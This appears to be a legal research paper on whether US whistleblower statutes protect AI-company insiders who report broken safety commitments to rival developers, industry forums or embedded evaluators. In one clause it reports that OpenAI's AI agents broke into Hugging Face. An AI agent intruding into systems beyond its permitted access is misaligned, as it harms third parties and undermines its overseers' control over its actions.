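# Legal protection for AI company insiders who report broken safety commitments to rival developers, industry bodies or private verifiers

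## What a protected report is, and who might receive one

Whistleblower laws forbid employers to punish workers who report certain kinds of wrongdoing, but the protection depends partly on who receives the report. Most of these laws list eligible recipients, typically government bodies, legislators and people inside the company. A worker who reports the same facts to anyone else may have no protection, even if the facts are accurate and the matter is serious.

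This condition could matter a great deal at the companies that build the most capable AI systems, which have made safety promises to governments, to the public and alongside one another. Many of these promises are voluntary. Keeping one can slow a developer down and reduce its revenue, which is easier to accept if its competitors are keeping theirs too. But developers cannot see inside each other's companies, and testing a competitor's released model reveals only part of what they would need to know. Apollo Research, an outside group that tests AI models for covert misbehaviour, argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that some of the most severe risks arise while a company is using a model internally, often long before release, and that many risks depend on the procedures around a model as much as on the model itself. A company's own employees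 can see how it uses its models internally and what procedures it follows.

Take an engineer at developer A. A has agreed with a competitor, developer B, that neither will put more than a fixed amount of computing power into a single training run. The engineer learns from A's internal logs that A went over the limit. She has at least five people or bodies she could tell:

- Her manager, who could stop the next run but may have approved this one.
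- The attorney general of her state, who can investigate and sue. California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November 2026, as ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported, over incidents including one in July in which OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.
- An embedded evaluator, a member of an outside checking organisation's staff who works inside A with access to its systems and people, and who could compare her account with A's records.
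- An industry forum to which A and B both belong.
- B itself.

B is limiting its own training because of A's promise, so it probably has the most use for the news. But B is very unlikely to be on a list of permitted recipients.

### The four tests

Whistleblower statutes differ in their wording, but they generally apply four tests to a report.

1. The reporter test: does the statute cover this person? Some statutes cover nearly all employees and others only a few. California's 2025 law on frontier AI is one of the narrower ones, and Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, traced the narrowing to late amendments.
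2. The subject test: is the report about something the statute covers?
3. The belief test: did the reporter have good enough grounds? She usually doesn't have to be right, but her belief has to be reasonable.
4. The recipient test: did she tell someone the statute accepts?

The subject test is a serious obstacle for reports about AI safety, because breaking a voluntary promise is often not illegal. If the training limit exists only in an agreement between A and B, exceeding it might give B a claim for breach of contract, or no claim at all. A statute that protects reports of lawbreaking won't cover the engineer for reporting that alone. She also has to point to a breach of law or to a danger of a kind that the statute names, such as a specific threat to public safety. A might have broken the law by telling its investors that it was keeping to the limit when it wasn't, or by failing to follow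 its published safety plan if a statute obliges it to.

If she can do that and also passes the reporter and belief tests, her protection depends only on the recipient test. She could be protected if she sends the logs and explanation to the attorney general, but not if she sends them to B.

### Two shields

The engineer can still be at risk after reporting to the right recipient, because she needs two kinds of legal protection. Retaliation protection bars A from dismissing or otherwise punishing her for the report. Secrecy immunity bars A, or a prosecutor, from taking her to court for revealing trade secrets or breaking her confidentiality agreement. The two often come from different laws, and she can have one without the other.

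Suppose she gives the logs in confidence to her own lawyer, solely to report a suspected violation of law. US federal law then gives her immunity from trade secret claims over that disclosure, but the immunity doesn't stop A from firing her. Suppose instead that she tells her manager, and a statute forbids A from punishing her for doing so. If she has also copied the logs to a laptop at home, A may still be able to sue her over the files.

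The lack of secrecy immunity matters especially here because the engineer's proof consists of training figures. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) gives compute and training information as examples of commercially sensitive material that the company cannot publish. The engineer could perhaps say that A broke its promise without revealing the figures, but B or the forum would have little reason to believe her over A's denial.

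### Recipients that the lists leave out

Here, a rival developer is a competing frontier AI company that has made the same commitment. For example, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised in September 2026 to let outside evaluators in, and both signed a White House accord on AI safety. An employee of one who saw it break either promise might reasonably want to tell the other. Some safety staff already work with other companies. According to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), Mikita Balesni, then a researcher at OpenAI, did "cross-company work" on OpenAI's commitments to keep its models open to monitoring. That was technical cooperation, which is different from telling a competitor that your employer has broken a commitment.

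An industry forum is a body that competing developers set up and govern. The best-known is the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Its members have since agreed to share some kinds of safety information. This kind of body is a difficult place for the engineer to report to because, if A belongs to the forum, she would be reporting A to a body that A helps to run.

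A private verifier is a non-government organisation that checks whether a developer keeps its commitments. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that studies the risk of humans losing control of AI, does this at both Anthropic and OpenAI. Some private verifiers are commercial firms, such as the consultancy Accenture, which is one of Anthropic's evaluators. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* noted that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for the work and that the two already run a joint business group. An insider deciding whom to trust would want to know about such ties. An open letter from a group of evaluators argues that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the companies they assess.

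Contact with a private verifier has already been at issue in an employment dispute. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired Balesni and two other safety researchers, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak said OpenAI told him he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. In The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, he recalled the company complaining about "unsanctioned channels". The newspaper also reported that OpenAI suspected the three of leaking details of its model designs to an external safety researcher, and that some of them had used disappearing messages. In KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Balesni denied ever sharing the company's intellectual property.

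In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, however, OpenAI said it fired the three for violating clear policies on sensitive information and for a breach of trust that went beyond what they had described. OpenAI denied that the decision had anything to do with raising safety concerns. The statement responded to an open letter in which the three said they dealt with outside parties in coordination with board members and senior executives, as Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reported.

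It is hard to tell from outside who is right. The dispute is also about how the researchers shared information, so it is not simply a case of someone reporting a broken commitment. Still, it suggests that an employer can invite a verifier in and yet treat a conversation with an outside safety organisation as misconduct if it happens outside the approved channel. The three researchers seem to have thought so too. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* quotes their request that OpenAI set out clearly how employees may work with external safety organisations.

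### The Right to Warn letter

AI company employees had asked for an outside channel two years earlier. On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of frontier AI companies, eleven of them from OpenAI, published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024). Six signed anonymously. They objected that broad confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns to anyone except the companies that might be failing to address them. They also identified the problem with the subject test: ordinary whistleblower protections focus on illegal activity, and many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated.

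The signatories called on companies to accept four principles:

1. A company would not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and would not punish such criticism by interfering with financial benefits that the employee had already earned.
2. It would provide a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with its board, with regulators and with "an appropriate independent organization with relevant expertise".
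3. It would let employees raise concerns with those same recipients and with the public, so long as trade secrets and other intellectual property had appropriate protection.
4. It would not retaliate against employees who made confidential information about risks public after other processes had failed.

The independent organisation in the letter resembles today's private verifiers. The principles do not mention competing developers, and they offer the engineer only limited secrecy immunity. The third principle would let her tell an independent organisation that A had exceeded its limit, but its exception for trade secrets could well cover the logs that prove it. The fourth would cover confidential material, but it would protect her only against retaliation, and only once she had tried other routes and gone public. The letter was a request to companies, so its principles would bind only those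 that adopted them.

### The pledges of September 2026

The idea of outside checking became much more prominent in September 2026. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* for slower development of advanced models, with embedded evaluators as the first step. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on 12 September that his company would also embed evaluators. Both companies promised the evaluators access like an employee's. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement, followed later that month. Under it, AI companies would "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", as quoted in CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026).

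CNBC listed funding, the level of access and the reporting structure among the questions the pledges left unanswered. Apollo Research, in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), welcomed the pledges but warned that embedded evaluations might achieve little if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if their findings had little influence on a company's decisions.

Anthropic moved first, announcing on 15 October that it had started to give a METR team employee-like access. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) describes the terms. Six METR researchers received company computers, office space and internal tools comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic's employees may share information with them as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk, except customer data, material under lawyer-client privilege and details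 of model architecture. Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance, but it cannot veto publication, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. METR is so far the only evaluator with this level of access. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit that does narrower reviews, needs Anthropic's approval before it publishes.

OpenAI followed on 16 November, naming Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Their terms vary and are more restrictive than METR's at Anthropic. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), a team of six from Apollo will work inside OpenAI for four months and may publicly explain the limits on its work. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reported that OpenAI will choose which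 staff Apollo can speak to. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot starting in early December and states that the access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but its full findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

By the start of December 2026, Anthropic had made substantial progress towards keeping its pledge, with one evaluator, and OpenAI had not yet kept Altman's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, took a similar view of OpenAI. He welcomed the assessments and found it plausible that they satisfied the White House accord, but judged that they fell short of employee-level access. In its defence, OpenAI said that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen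 these relationships over time (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

The difference between these terms would matter a lot to the engineer. If A had let METR in on Anthropic's terms, she could probably show the training logs to an evaluator much as she would to a colleague, since the excluded categories that Infobae listed do not include compute figures. On Apollo's terms at OpenAI, she would first need to be on a list of employees approved by A. If she were not on it and approached an evaluator anyway, Boise State Public Radio reported, the evaluator would have to involve A before any substantive conversation. The evaluator could ask for permission to speak to her, but it could not publish what she said unless A formally confirmed it or the evaluator established it independently. A would already know that she had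 come forward by the time the evaluator heard her story.

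## Who counts as a recipient under United States law

The United States has no single federal whistleblower law, as Sayidali, Ganz and Koch noted in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (2026). State employment statutes protect some reports, and federal statutes protect others, mostly about particular kinds of wrongdoing such as securities fraud. The engineer would have to find a statute that covers her and then check which recipients it lists.

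### California

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have their headquarters in California, so California law probably covers many of the people who might see a developer break a commitment.

The California Labor Code's *Section 1102.5* (2021) protects employees in every industry. It covers reports to "a government or law enforcement agency", to the employee's superiors, and to a fellow employee who has the power to investigate or correct the problem. It also protects an employee who gives information to a public body conducting an investigation, hearing or inquiry. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the information discloses a violation of a law or regulation.

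The section does not apply to an employer's action against an employee who violates the confidentiality of trade secret information. If A's training figures are trade secrets, A could argue that it dismissed the engineer for revealing them, even if she revealed them only to the attorney general. The federal immunity from trade secret claims also covers confidential reports to officials, but it wouldn't prevent the dismissal.

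SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier AI, added a second list of recipients in section 1107.1 of the Labor Code. As FindLaw reproduces it, the section protects a "covered employee" who informs the attorney general, "a federal authority", a superior, or a fellow covered employee who can investigate or fix the issue. Covered employees are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk even if nobody has broken a law. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by a legal research institute, notes that a catastrophic risk must be one of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

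The new list is wider than the old one on subject matter but narrower on recipients:

- The internal investigator has to be a covered employee too. A compliance lawyer with no responsibility for safety incidents might not count.
- California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports that SB 53 requires from developers, is not on the list.
- It is unclear whether "a federal authority" includes a member of Congress, or whether "the Attorney General" is California's or the federal one, as Luskin (2025), in *California’s New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, observed.

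These gaps matter most when the engineer is warning about a danger that breaks no law. If she can point to a violation of law, a report to any government agency would qualify under the general statute, which Section 1107.1 leaves in force. SB 53 makes violations easier to identify because it requires large developers to follow their own published safety frameworks. LawAI explains that any employee with reasonable cause to believe that a large developer is not complying with its framework can report that as a violation of law.

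Section 1107.1 also forbids contracts that prevent these disclosures, but only when the recipient is on the list, so the ban would not cover a confidentiality agreement that stops her from contacting B.

### New York

New York's Labor Law section 740 protects an employee who discloses a practice "to a supervisor or to a public body". Public bodies include Congress, state legislatures, elected local bodies and their members, as well as courts, regulators, prosecutors and police. A supervisor can be anyone in the employer's organisation who directs the employee's work or has managerial authority to correct the violation. The statute also protects former employees and many independent contractors.

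The employee can report either a violation of law or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. There is no minimum number of deaths, and LawAI notes that serious harm to even one person can be enough. This requirement is much easier for an engineer at an AI company to meet than the catastrophic-risk part of SB 53.

New York, however, normally requires the employee to make a good-faith effort to tell a supervisor and to give the employer a reasonable opportunity to fix the problem before she goes to a public body. She can skip this step in some circumstances, including when the danger is imminent and serious, or when she reasonably believes that the supervisor already knows and won't act.

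Section 740 also protects an employee who "objects to, or refuses to participate in" the practice, and this part doesn't specify a recipient. The engineer could argue that she was objecting to A's training run when she told B about it. The argument looks weak, because the legislature wrote a detailed list of who can receive disclosures, and that list would have little effect if an employee could avoid it by calling a disclosure an objection.

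### The federal securities statutes

If A misled its investors about keeping to the training limit, two federal statutes might help.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protects employees who report suspected fraud against shareholders and some related offences. Its retaliation section, 18 U.S.C. 1514A, covers reports to a federal regulatory or law enforcement agency, any member or committee of Congress, "a person with supervisory authority over the employee", or anyone else "working for the employer" who has authority to investigate, discover or terminate misconduct. The section applies mainly to publicly traded companies and their contractors, so it might not cover the engineer if A is privately held.

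Courts have read this list strictly. In *Tides v. Boeing* (2011), Boeing had fired two auditors after they spoke to a newspaper reporter about problems with the company's financial controls. The auditors argued that the statute also protects employees who "cause information to be provided" to Congress or a regulator, and that a press report could do this. The federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit, which includes California, rejected this argument. The engineer would face the same difficulty if she told B in the hope that B would alert the authorities.

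The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 offers better remedies, including double back pay, and its protection is not limited to employees of public companies. But it defines a whistleblower as someone who provides information about a securities violation "to the Commission", meaning the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The Supreme Court applied that definition in *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018). Paul Somers, a vice president at a property company that owned data centres, said the company had fired him after he reported suspected securities violations to senior management. The Court held unanimously that Dodd-Frank did not protect him because he had not reported to the SEC before he lost his job.

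Somers had told the people employers usually want staff to tell first, and Sarbanes-Oxley lists those people as recipients. The Court still wouldn't add them to Dodd-Frank's definition, so it seems very unlikely that a court would add a competitor.

### Bills before Congress

The main federal proposal is the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), or S. 1792, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced with five colleagues from both parties. It would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report violations of federal law, security failures that might let someone steal advanced AI technology, or a company's failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger".

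Its recipient list resembles the one in Sarbanes-Oxley. Outside the company, the list includes "the appropriate regulatory official or the Attorney General", a regulatory or law enforcement agency, and any member or committee of Congress. Inside, it includes a supervisor and "another individual working for the employer" whom the reporter reasonably believes can investigate or address the misconduct. It doesn't name private verifiers, industry forums or competitors. Its protections could not be waived by an employer's contract, but they would cover only reports to the listed recipients.

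Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, support the bill but criticise the phrase about failing to respond appropriately. They argue that an employer could cite almost any response, however cosmetic, to claim that the report was unprotected. They also want the bill to cover violations of state AI law, which it currently leaves out.

The bill has made little formal progress. *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Senator Grassley's office, describes a letter from 22 groups urging the chairman of the responsible Senate committee to back the bill. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons submitted an amendment to the annual defence bill containing what Sayidali and colleagues call nearly identical protections. The Congressional Record (2026) for 24 June shows that the Senate ordered the amendment "to lie on the table", which leaves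 it available for later consideration without adopting it.

Grassley then sought unanimous consent in late September, a procedure that lets the Senate pass a bill quickly if no senator objects. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) still described the bill as pending on 5 November. Congress was still negotiating the defence bill at the start of December, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Any bill that doesn't pass before the new Congress convenes in January 2027 will lapse, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

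Two other proposals would give private verifiers an official role. The first began as the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June 2026. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reported that the draft had its own whistleblower protections and would have required the largest developers to undergo third-party audits twice a year. The draft was later split into 11 bills. According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), the safety rules went into the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), introduced on 23 July, which would have "independent verification organizations" review frontier developers.

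By December, Trahan was reworking the FRONTIER Act and might advance it without Obernolte. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that the new version would override only state AI laws that are less strict.

The second is a draft bill that Anthropic has shared privately with members of Congress. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) says the bill would require developers to protect whistleblowers and undergo regular reviews by evaluators registered with the Department of Commerce. An evaluator that found an imminent risk of a kind named in the bill would have to report it to the department within 72 hours.

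A verifier is a protected recipient only if the retaliation clause names it or uses words broad enough to include it. Without such wording, a law could require company A to open its records to a verifier and still leave A free to dismiss an engineer who approached that verifier on her own initiative. The 72-hour rule could get her warning to the government, but it wouldn't by itself protect her job.

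### The lists compared

In this table, "not named" means the statute doesn't mention private verifiers. A verifier might still fit within a broader phrase, such as "working for the employer".

| Statute | Regulator | Legislator | Supervisor | Internal investigator | Private verifier | Industry forum | Rival | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California 1102.5 | Yes | If part of a public body's inquiry; otherwise unclear | Yes | Yes | Not named | No | No | No |
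| California 1107.1 | Attorney general or federal authority | Unclear | Yes | If also a covered employee | Not named | No | No | No |
| New York 740 | Yes, usually after a supervisor | Yes, usually after a supervisor | Yes | If a manager who can correct the problem | Not named | No | No | No |
| Sarbanes-Oxley | Federal | Congress | Yes | Yes | Not named | No | No | No |
| Dodd-Frank | SEC | Only if she also told the SEC | Only if she also told the SEC | Only if she also told the SEC | Not named | No | No | No |
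| S. 1792 (pending) | Yes | Congress | Yes | Yes | Not named | No | No | No |

### The engineer's five choices

Suppose the engineer works in California and A's published safety framework contains the training limit. Exceeding the limit would then probably violate SB 53. Suppose also that the oversized run created a substantial and specific danger to public safety, and that A ignored it. S. 1792 could protect her only if this second assumption holds, because it doesn't cover breaches of state law.

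- Her manager is an eligible recipient under both California law and S. 1792. It shouldn't matter in California if he approved the run himself. The state's supreme court held in *People ex rel. Garcia-Brower v. Kolla's* (2023) that section 1102.5 can protect a report of something the recipient already knows.
- The state attorney general is eligible under California law, subject to the trade secret exception in section 1102.5. Under S. 1792, a state attorney general probably counts as a law enforcement agency. Gitau and colleagues recommend adding state attorneys general to the list expressly, which would remove the doubt.
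- The embedded evaluator is on neither list by name. California's wording is the harder to stretch, because it requires an internal investigator to be another "employee".
- The industry forum is on neither list. If A's head of safety also represents A at the forum, telling him could be protected, but only because of his job at A.
- B is on neither list.

It would be risky for her to tell both the attorney general, to gain protection, and B, to get the news to the company that needs it. If A dismissed her, section 1107.1 would first require her to show that her protected report contributed to the dismissal. A would then have to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate, independent reasons. That standard is normally hard for an employer to meet, but giving confidential information to a competitor would be a very strong independent reason.

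She would have a better case if A discovered her conversation with B and fired her mainly to stop her from going to the attorney general. Section 1102.5 forbids retaliation based on a belief that an employee "disclosed or may disclose" information to a listed recipient. She would need evidence of A's motive, which might be hard to get.

### Laws without a recipient list

Some US laws protect reports without specifying who must receive them. The broadest is the Whistleblower Protection Act, which covers federal employees. It protects "any disclosure" that an employee reasonably believes shows a violation of law, a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, or certain other misconduct.

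Robert MacLean, a federal air marshal, relied on it after he spoke to a journalist. In 2003, soon after a briefing about a possible hijacking plot, he learned that the Transportation Security Administration was cancelling overnight missions from Las Vegas to save money. He complained internally without success and then told an MSNBC reporter. The agency reversed its decision after the story appeared, and fired him when it later discovered he was the source.

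In *Department of Homeland Security v. MacLean* (2015), the Supreme Court ruled for MacLean by seven votes to two. The Act has an exception for disclosures "specifically prohibited by law". The agency's regulations forbade his disclosure, but the Court held that a regulation was not a "law" under this exception. The justices didn't need to decide whether a reporter was a proper recipient, because the Act has no general limit on recipients. It does restrict who can receive the most sensitive material, such as classified information, which employees have to disclose through particular official channels.

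The engineer can't use the Act because she doesn't work for the government. A separate statute, 41 U.S.C. 4712, covers employees of federal contractors and could matter if A sells its models to federal agencies. Unlike the Act, it has a list of recipients, which includes only public officials, courts and people inside the contractor. The wrongdoing also generally has to relate to a federal contract or federal funds.

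Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 is closer to what the insider needs, since it applies to private employers. Its opposition clause protects an employee who "has opposed any practice" that the Act makes unlawful, and it doesn't specify a recipient. A complaint to someone outside the company can qualify if she makes it in a reasonable way. But the practice must be employment discrimination or retaliation, and exceeding a limit on computing power is neither.

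Section 7 of the National Labor Relations Act protects "concerted activities" for "mutual aid or protection", whether or not the workers belong to a union. In *Eastex v. NLRB* (1978), workers at a paper company wanted to distribute a newsletter that discussed a state constitutional provision and the federal minimum wage. The Supreme Court held that employees don't lose this protection just because they try to improve their position through channels outside their employer.

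An earlier decision, *Jefferson Standard* (1953), set a limit. During a dispute over their contract, technicians at a North Carolina television station handed out leaflets that attacked the quality of the station's programmes but didn't mention the dispute. The Court allowed the station to fire them for disloyalty.

The engineer would struggle under both decisions. She is acting alone, and her complaint is about a danger to the public, not her pay or working conditions. If she supervises other staff, section 7 probably doesn't cover her. Her position would improve if several engineers complained together that A was punishing people who raised safety problems, because that concerns their treatment at work. But if they gave a competitor damaging information about A, A could still use the argument that succeeded in *Jefferson Standard*.

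California also allows employees to sue over a dismissal that violates public policy. Luskin thinks this claim gives AI employees significant rights without SB 53's restrictive definitions. The claim has no list of eligible recipients, but the engineer would have to identify a fundamental policy, grounded in existing law, that A violated by firing her. California's statutes encourage reports to the authorities and within companies, but it would be much harder to find a policy that favours reports to competitors.

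### The case for closed lists, and against them

Confidentiality is the most obvious reason to limit recipients. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, warned that an overly broad law might let disgruntled employees take important technical secrets to competitors with impunity. S. 1792 protects warnings about dangers only if they are made to officials or within the company. Bullock and Arnold considered this limit sensible, while acknowledging that it leaves out the media and watchdog groups. The concern is especially serious for security failures. An engineer who told B that A's model weights were easy to steal would be spreading knowledge of the weakness she wanted A to fix.

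Officials also have powers that private recipients lack. An attorney general can demand documents, question witnesses and hear the company's side before acting. As a rival, B also has a commercial interest in believing the worst about A, or in using the accusation as an excuse to abandon its own promise.

Employers also have a legitimate interest in correcting mistakes before an accusation damages them. The engineer could have misread the logs, or the run could have fallen under an exception she didn't know about. New York's requirement to tell a supervisor first gives the company a chance to explain.

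The first argument against closed lists is that some official recipients lack power or expertise. LawAI argues that California's attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when a catastrophic risk involves no violation of law, and that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over such risks. It also recommends that the state's agencies acquire the specialist expertise to evaluate them. If the engineer's report concerns a purely voluntary limit on training, the official who receives it may be unable to assess it or act on it.

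Official recipients may also be unable to tell B what they learn. Luskin notes that SB 53 bars the attorney general from publishing whistleblower information that would compromise a developer's trade secrets. There are good reasons for this, but it means the engineer could report to the right person and keep her job, and B could still be limiting its own training because it believed A was doing the same.

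Gitau and colleagues object that employees must choose between official channels that may not work and going public without protection. They would protect public disclosure if the employee has already reported and nobody took adequate action within a reasonable time, if she reasonably believes that there is an imminent and serious danger, or if she reasonably believes that the other channels would be futile or would lead to retaliation or concealment. They would still exclude classified information. They call such protection unprecedented in the United States, which seems too strong given that MacLean won his case after speaking to a reporter, but it would be a major change for most private-sector employees.

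Under their proposal, the engineer might be protected if she published her evidence, where B could read it, but not if she gave it to B alone. This would be odd, because a private report could do A less harm, particularly if she said only that A had exceeded the limit and didn't share the logs.

The arguments for closed lists are persuasive against unrestricted reports to competitors but much weaker against reports to private verifiers. A verifier such as METR has the expertise to understand training logs, has no competing model to sell, and may already have A's permission to see confidential material. Adding it to a recipient list would create far less risk of leaked secrets than adding B. None of the enacted statutes in the table expressly lists private verifiers as recipients, and neither does S. 1792.

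## When a report to a private verifier is protected

If A fired the engineer for talking to an embedded evaluator, her lawyer would have to fit the evaluator into a category the statutes already list. The lawyer could argue that the evaluator works for A, is a kind of government body, or was only passing her report on to one.

### The evaluator as someone working for A

Sarbanes-Oxley and S. 1792, a U.S. Senate bill, both protect reports to an internal investigator who is "working for the employer". S. 1792 is slightly broader, because the reporter only needs a reasonable belief that the investigator can deal with the problem.

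Neither text requires the recipient to be an employee. If a company hires an outside firm to run its compliance hotline, the firm's operators clearly fit the phrase because they take reports on the company's behalf. An outside lawyer the company asks to investigate a complaint should fit too.

An outside auditor is a harder case, as the staffing at Boeing in *Tides v. The Boeing Co* (Silverman, 2011) illustrates. The group that tested Boeing's computer controls had about ten Boeing employees and about seventy contract auditors from PricewaterhouseCoopers. The two men Boeing later fired had complained that the company gave these contractors managerial authority over its own staff. A contractor with that authority was working for Boeing in any ordinary sense. Deloitte & Touche, Boeing's external auditor, instead reported each year on whether Boeing's assessment of its own controls was sound.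 The court did not have to decide whether a report to either firm would be protected.

An embedded evaluator works day to day much like the contractors, but its purpose is similar to Deloitte's. METR's researchers work inside Anthropic much as colleagues do, but Anthropic can't veto what they publish. If A had the same arrangement, it could argue that the evaluator was examining A rather than working for it.

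Judge Silverman's account of the legislative history partly supports each side. He quoted a Senate committee report that described the internal recipients as "appropriate individuals within their company", which favours A. But he concluded that Congress wanted to protect reports to people with "the capacity or authority to act effectively on the information". An evaluator who can question A's staff, inspect its logs and take the results to its board could fairly be described that way.

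California's wording is narrower. The natural reading of "another employee" in section 1102.5 is an employee of the same company. The wording in *Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025) is slightly broader. It protects reports to "another covered employee", defined by responsibility for the risk of critical safety incidents, without specifying the employer. A METR researcher might therefore qualify, since she is an employee of METR and assessing those risks may be most of her job. The act also requires courts to construe it liberally.

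But the rest of the section makes this reading awkward. A developer must notify all covered employees of their rights, and a large developer must also give them an anonymous internal process for raising concerns, with monthly updates. It would be odd for A to owe all this to METR's staff, though not absurd if they work in A's offices. LawAI reads the law as giving evaluation providers no protection, which implies that they are not covered employees, and a court would probably agree.

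The lawyer might also argue that A is the evaluator's joint employer. The law firm Greenberg Traurig cites California's expansive definitions of "employee" and joint employer liability in suggesting that developers make sure their contractors follow the law too. If A directed the evaluator's hours and tasks, she might be A's employee as well as METR's. But the control that supports this argument would also undermine her independence, and so weaken the verification.

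California courts read the Labor Code in favour of employees, as the state's supreme court did in *People ex rel. Garcia-Brower v. Kolla's, Inc* (Liu, 2023). A nightclub had fired a bartender who complained to its owner about unpaid wages. The trial judge ruled against her claim under section 1102.5 because she had complained to her employer and not to the government. He was using an outdated version of the law. The section protected only reports to government and law enforcement agencies when it was written in 1984, and the legislature added reports to supervisors and internal investigators in 2013. This history is a problem for the engineer, because a court could reasonably leave it to the legislature to decide whether to add outside evaluators too.

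### The evaluator as an arm of government

Two California laws from September 2026 give private verifiers a form of official status, but neither makes it much easier to call a verifier a government agency.

Under SB 813, the state's Government Operations Agency will designate some auditors as "independent verification organizations". According to the text in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the agency has until 1 January 2028 to write the application requirements and criteria. It must consider whether an applicant has enough technical expertise and is free from the control of the company it assesses. A verifier can accept payment from that company at market rates, but not on terms that depend on the result. The office of Senator McNerney, the bill's author, describes the framework as voluntary, and the law contains an express provision that no developer is required to hire a verifier.

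AB 1405 sets up a public register. Under the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), only registered auditors will be allowed to conduct a "covered AI audit" from 1 January 2029. This is an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems that an AI system or model needs to comply with state law. A check on A's promise to B would qualify only if the promise was also part of something state law requires, such as A's published safety framework.

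Official approval does not normally turn a private firm into a public body. The US Supreme Court has dealt with a similar question under the Constitution, which mostly restrains governments rather than private companies. In *Jackson v. Metropolitan Edison* (1974), it held that a privately owned electricity company was not acting as the state when it cut off a customer, even though the state regulated it heavily. But in *Lebron v. National Railroad Passenger Corporation* (1995), it treated the passenger railway Amtrak as part of the government for free speech purposes, because Congress had created Amtrak by a special law to pursue government objectives and the government kept permanent power to appoint most of its board.

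These cases are a sensible guide to the meaning of "agency" in a whistleblower statute, though they don't control it. METR looks much more like the electricity company than Amtrak, because California did not create it and does not appoint its directors.

Details of the new laws also suggest that private verifiers do not exercise government authority. The state must publish a statement that registration under AB 1405 is not an endorsement. The auditor delivers its report to the company it has audited, not to the state. An earlier version of SB 813 would have let state-designated bodies certify AI models and withdraw the certification, with a legal presumption that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care. The legislature removed those powers, which would have given the bodies a better claim to be exercising government authority.

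New York's definition of a public body is a little wider than California's because it includes an "instrumentality" of a public agency. That might cover a firm that an agency hires to carry out its inspections, but probably not one that A hires, even if the firm holds a state designation.

Anthropic's draft federal bill would bring evaluators closer to government through compulsory reviews and a 72-hour reporting duty. But according to Baker Botts, only the Department of Commerce could seek to block a model, and it would have to ask a federal judge. The evaluator could investigate and report, like many public inspectors, but could not order A to do anything.

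The engineer would have a much stronger case if the state's attorney general had engaged METR to examine A's records as part of an investigation, because telling METR would then be very close to telling the attorney general. Protection therefore depends largely on whom the verifier is acting for, and an embedded evaluator is normally there at the developer's invitation.

### The evaluator as a messenger

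The auditors in *Tides v. Boeing* relied on the Sarbanes-Oxley phrase "cause information to be provided", which seems promising for anyone who reports through an intermediary.

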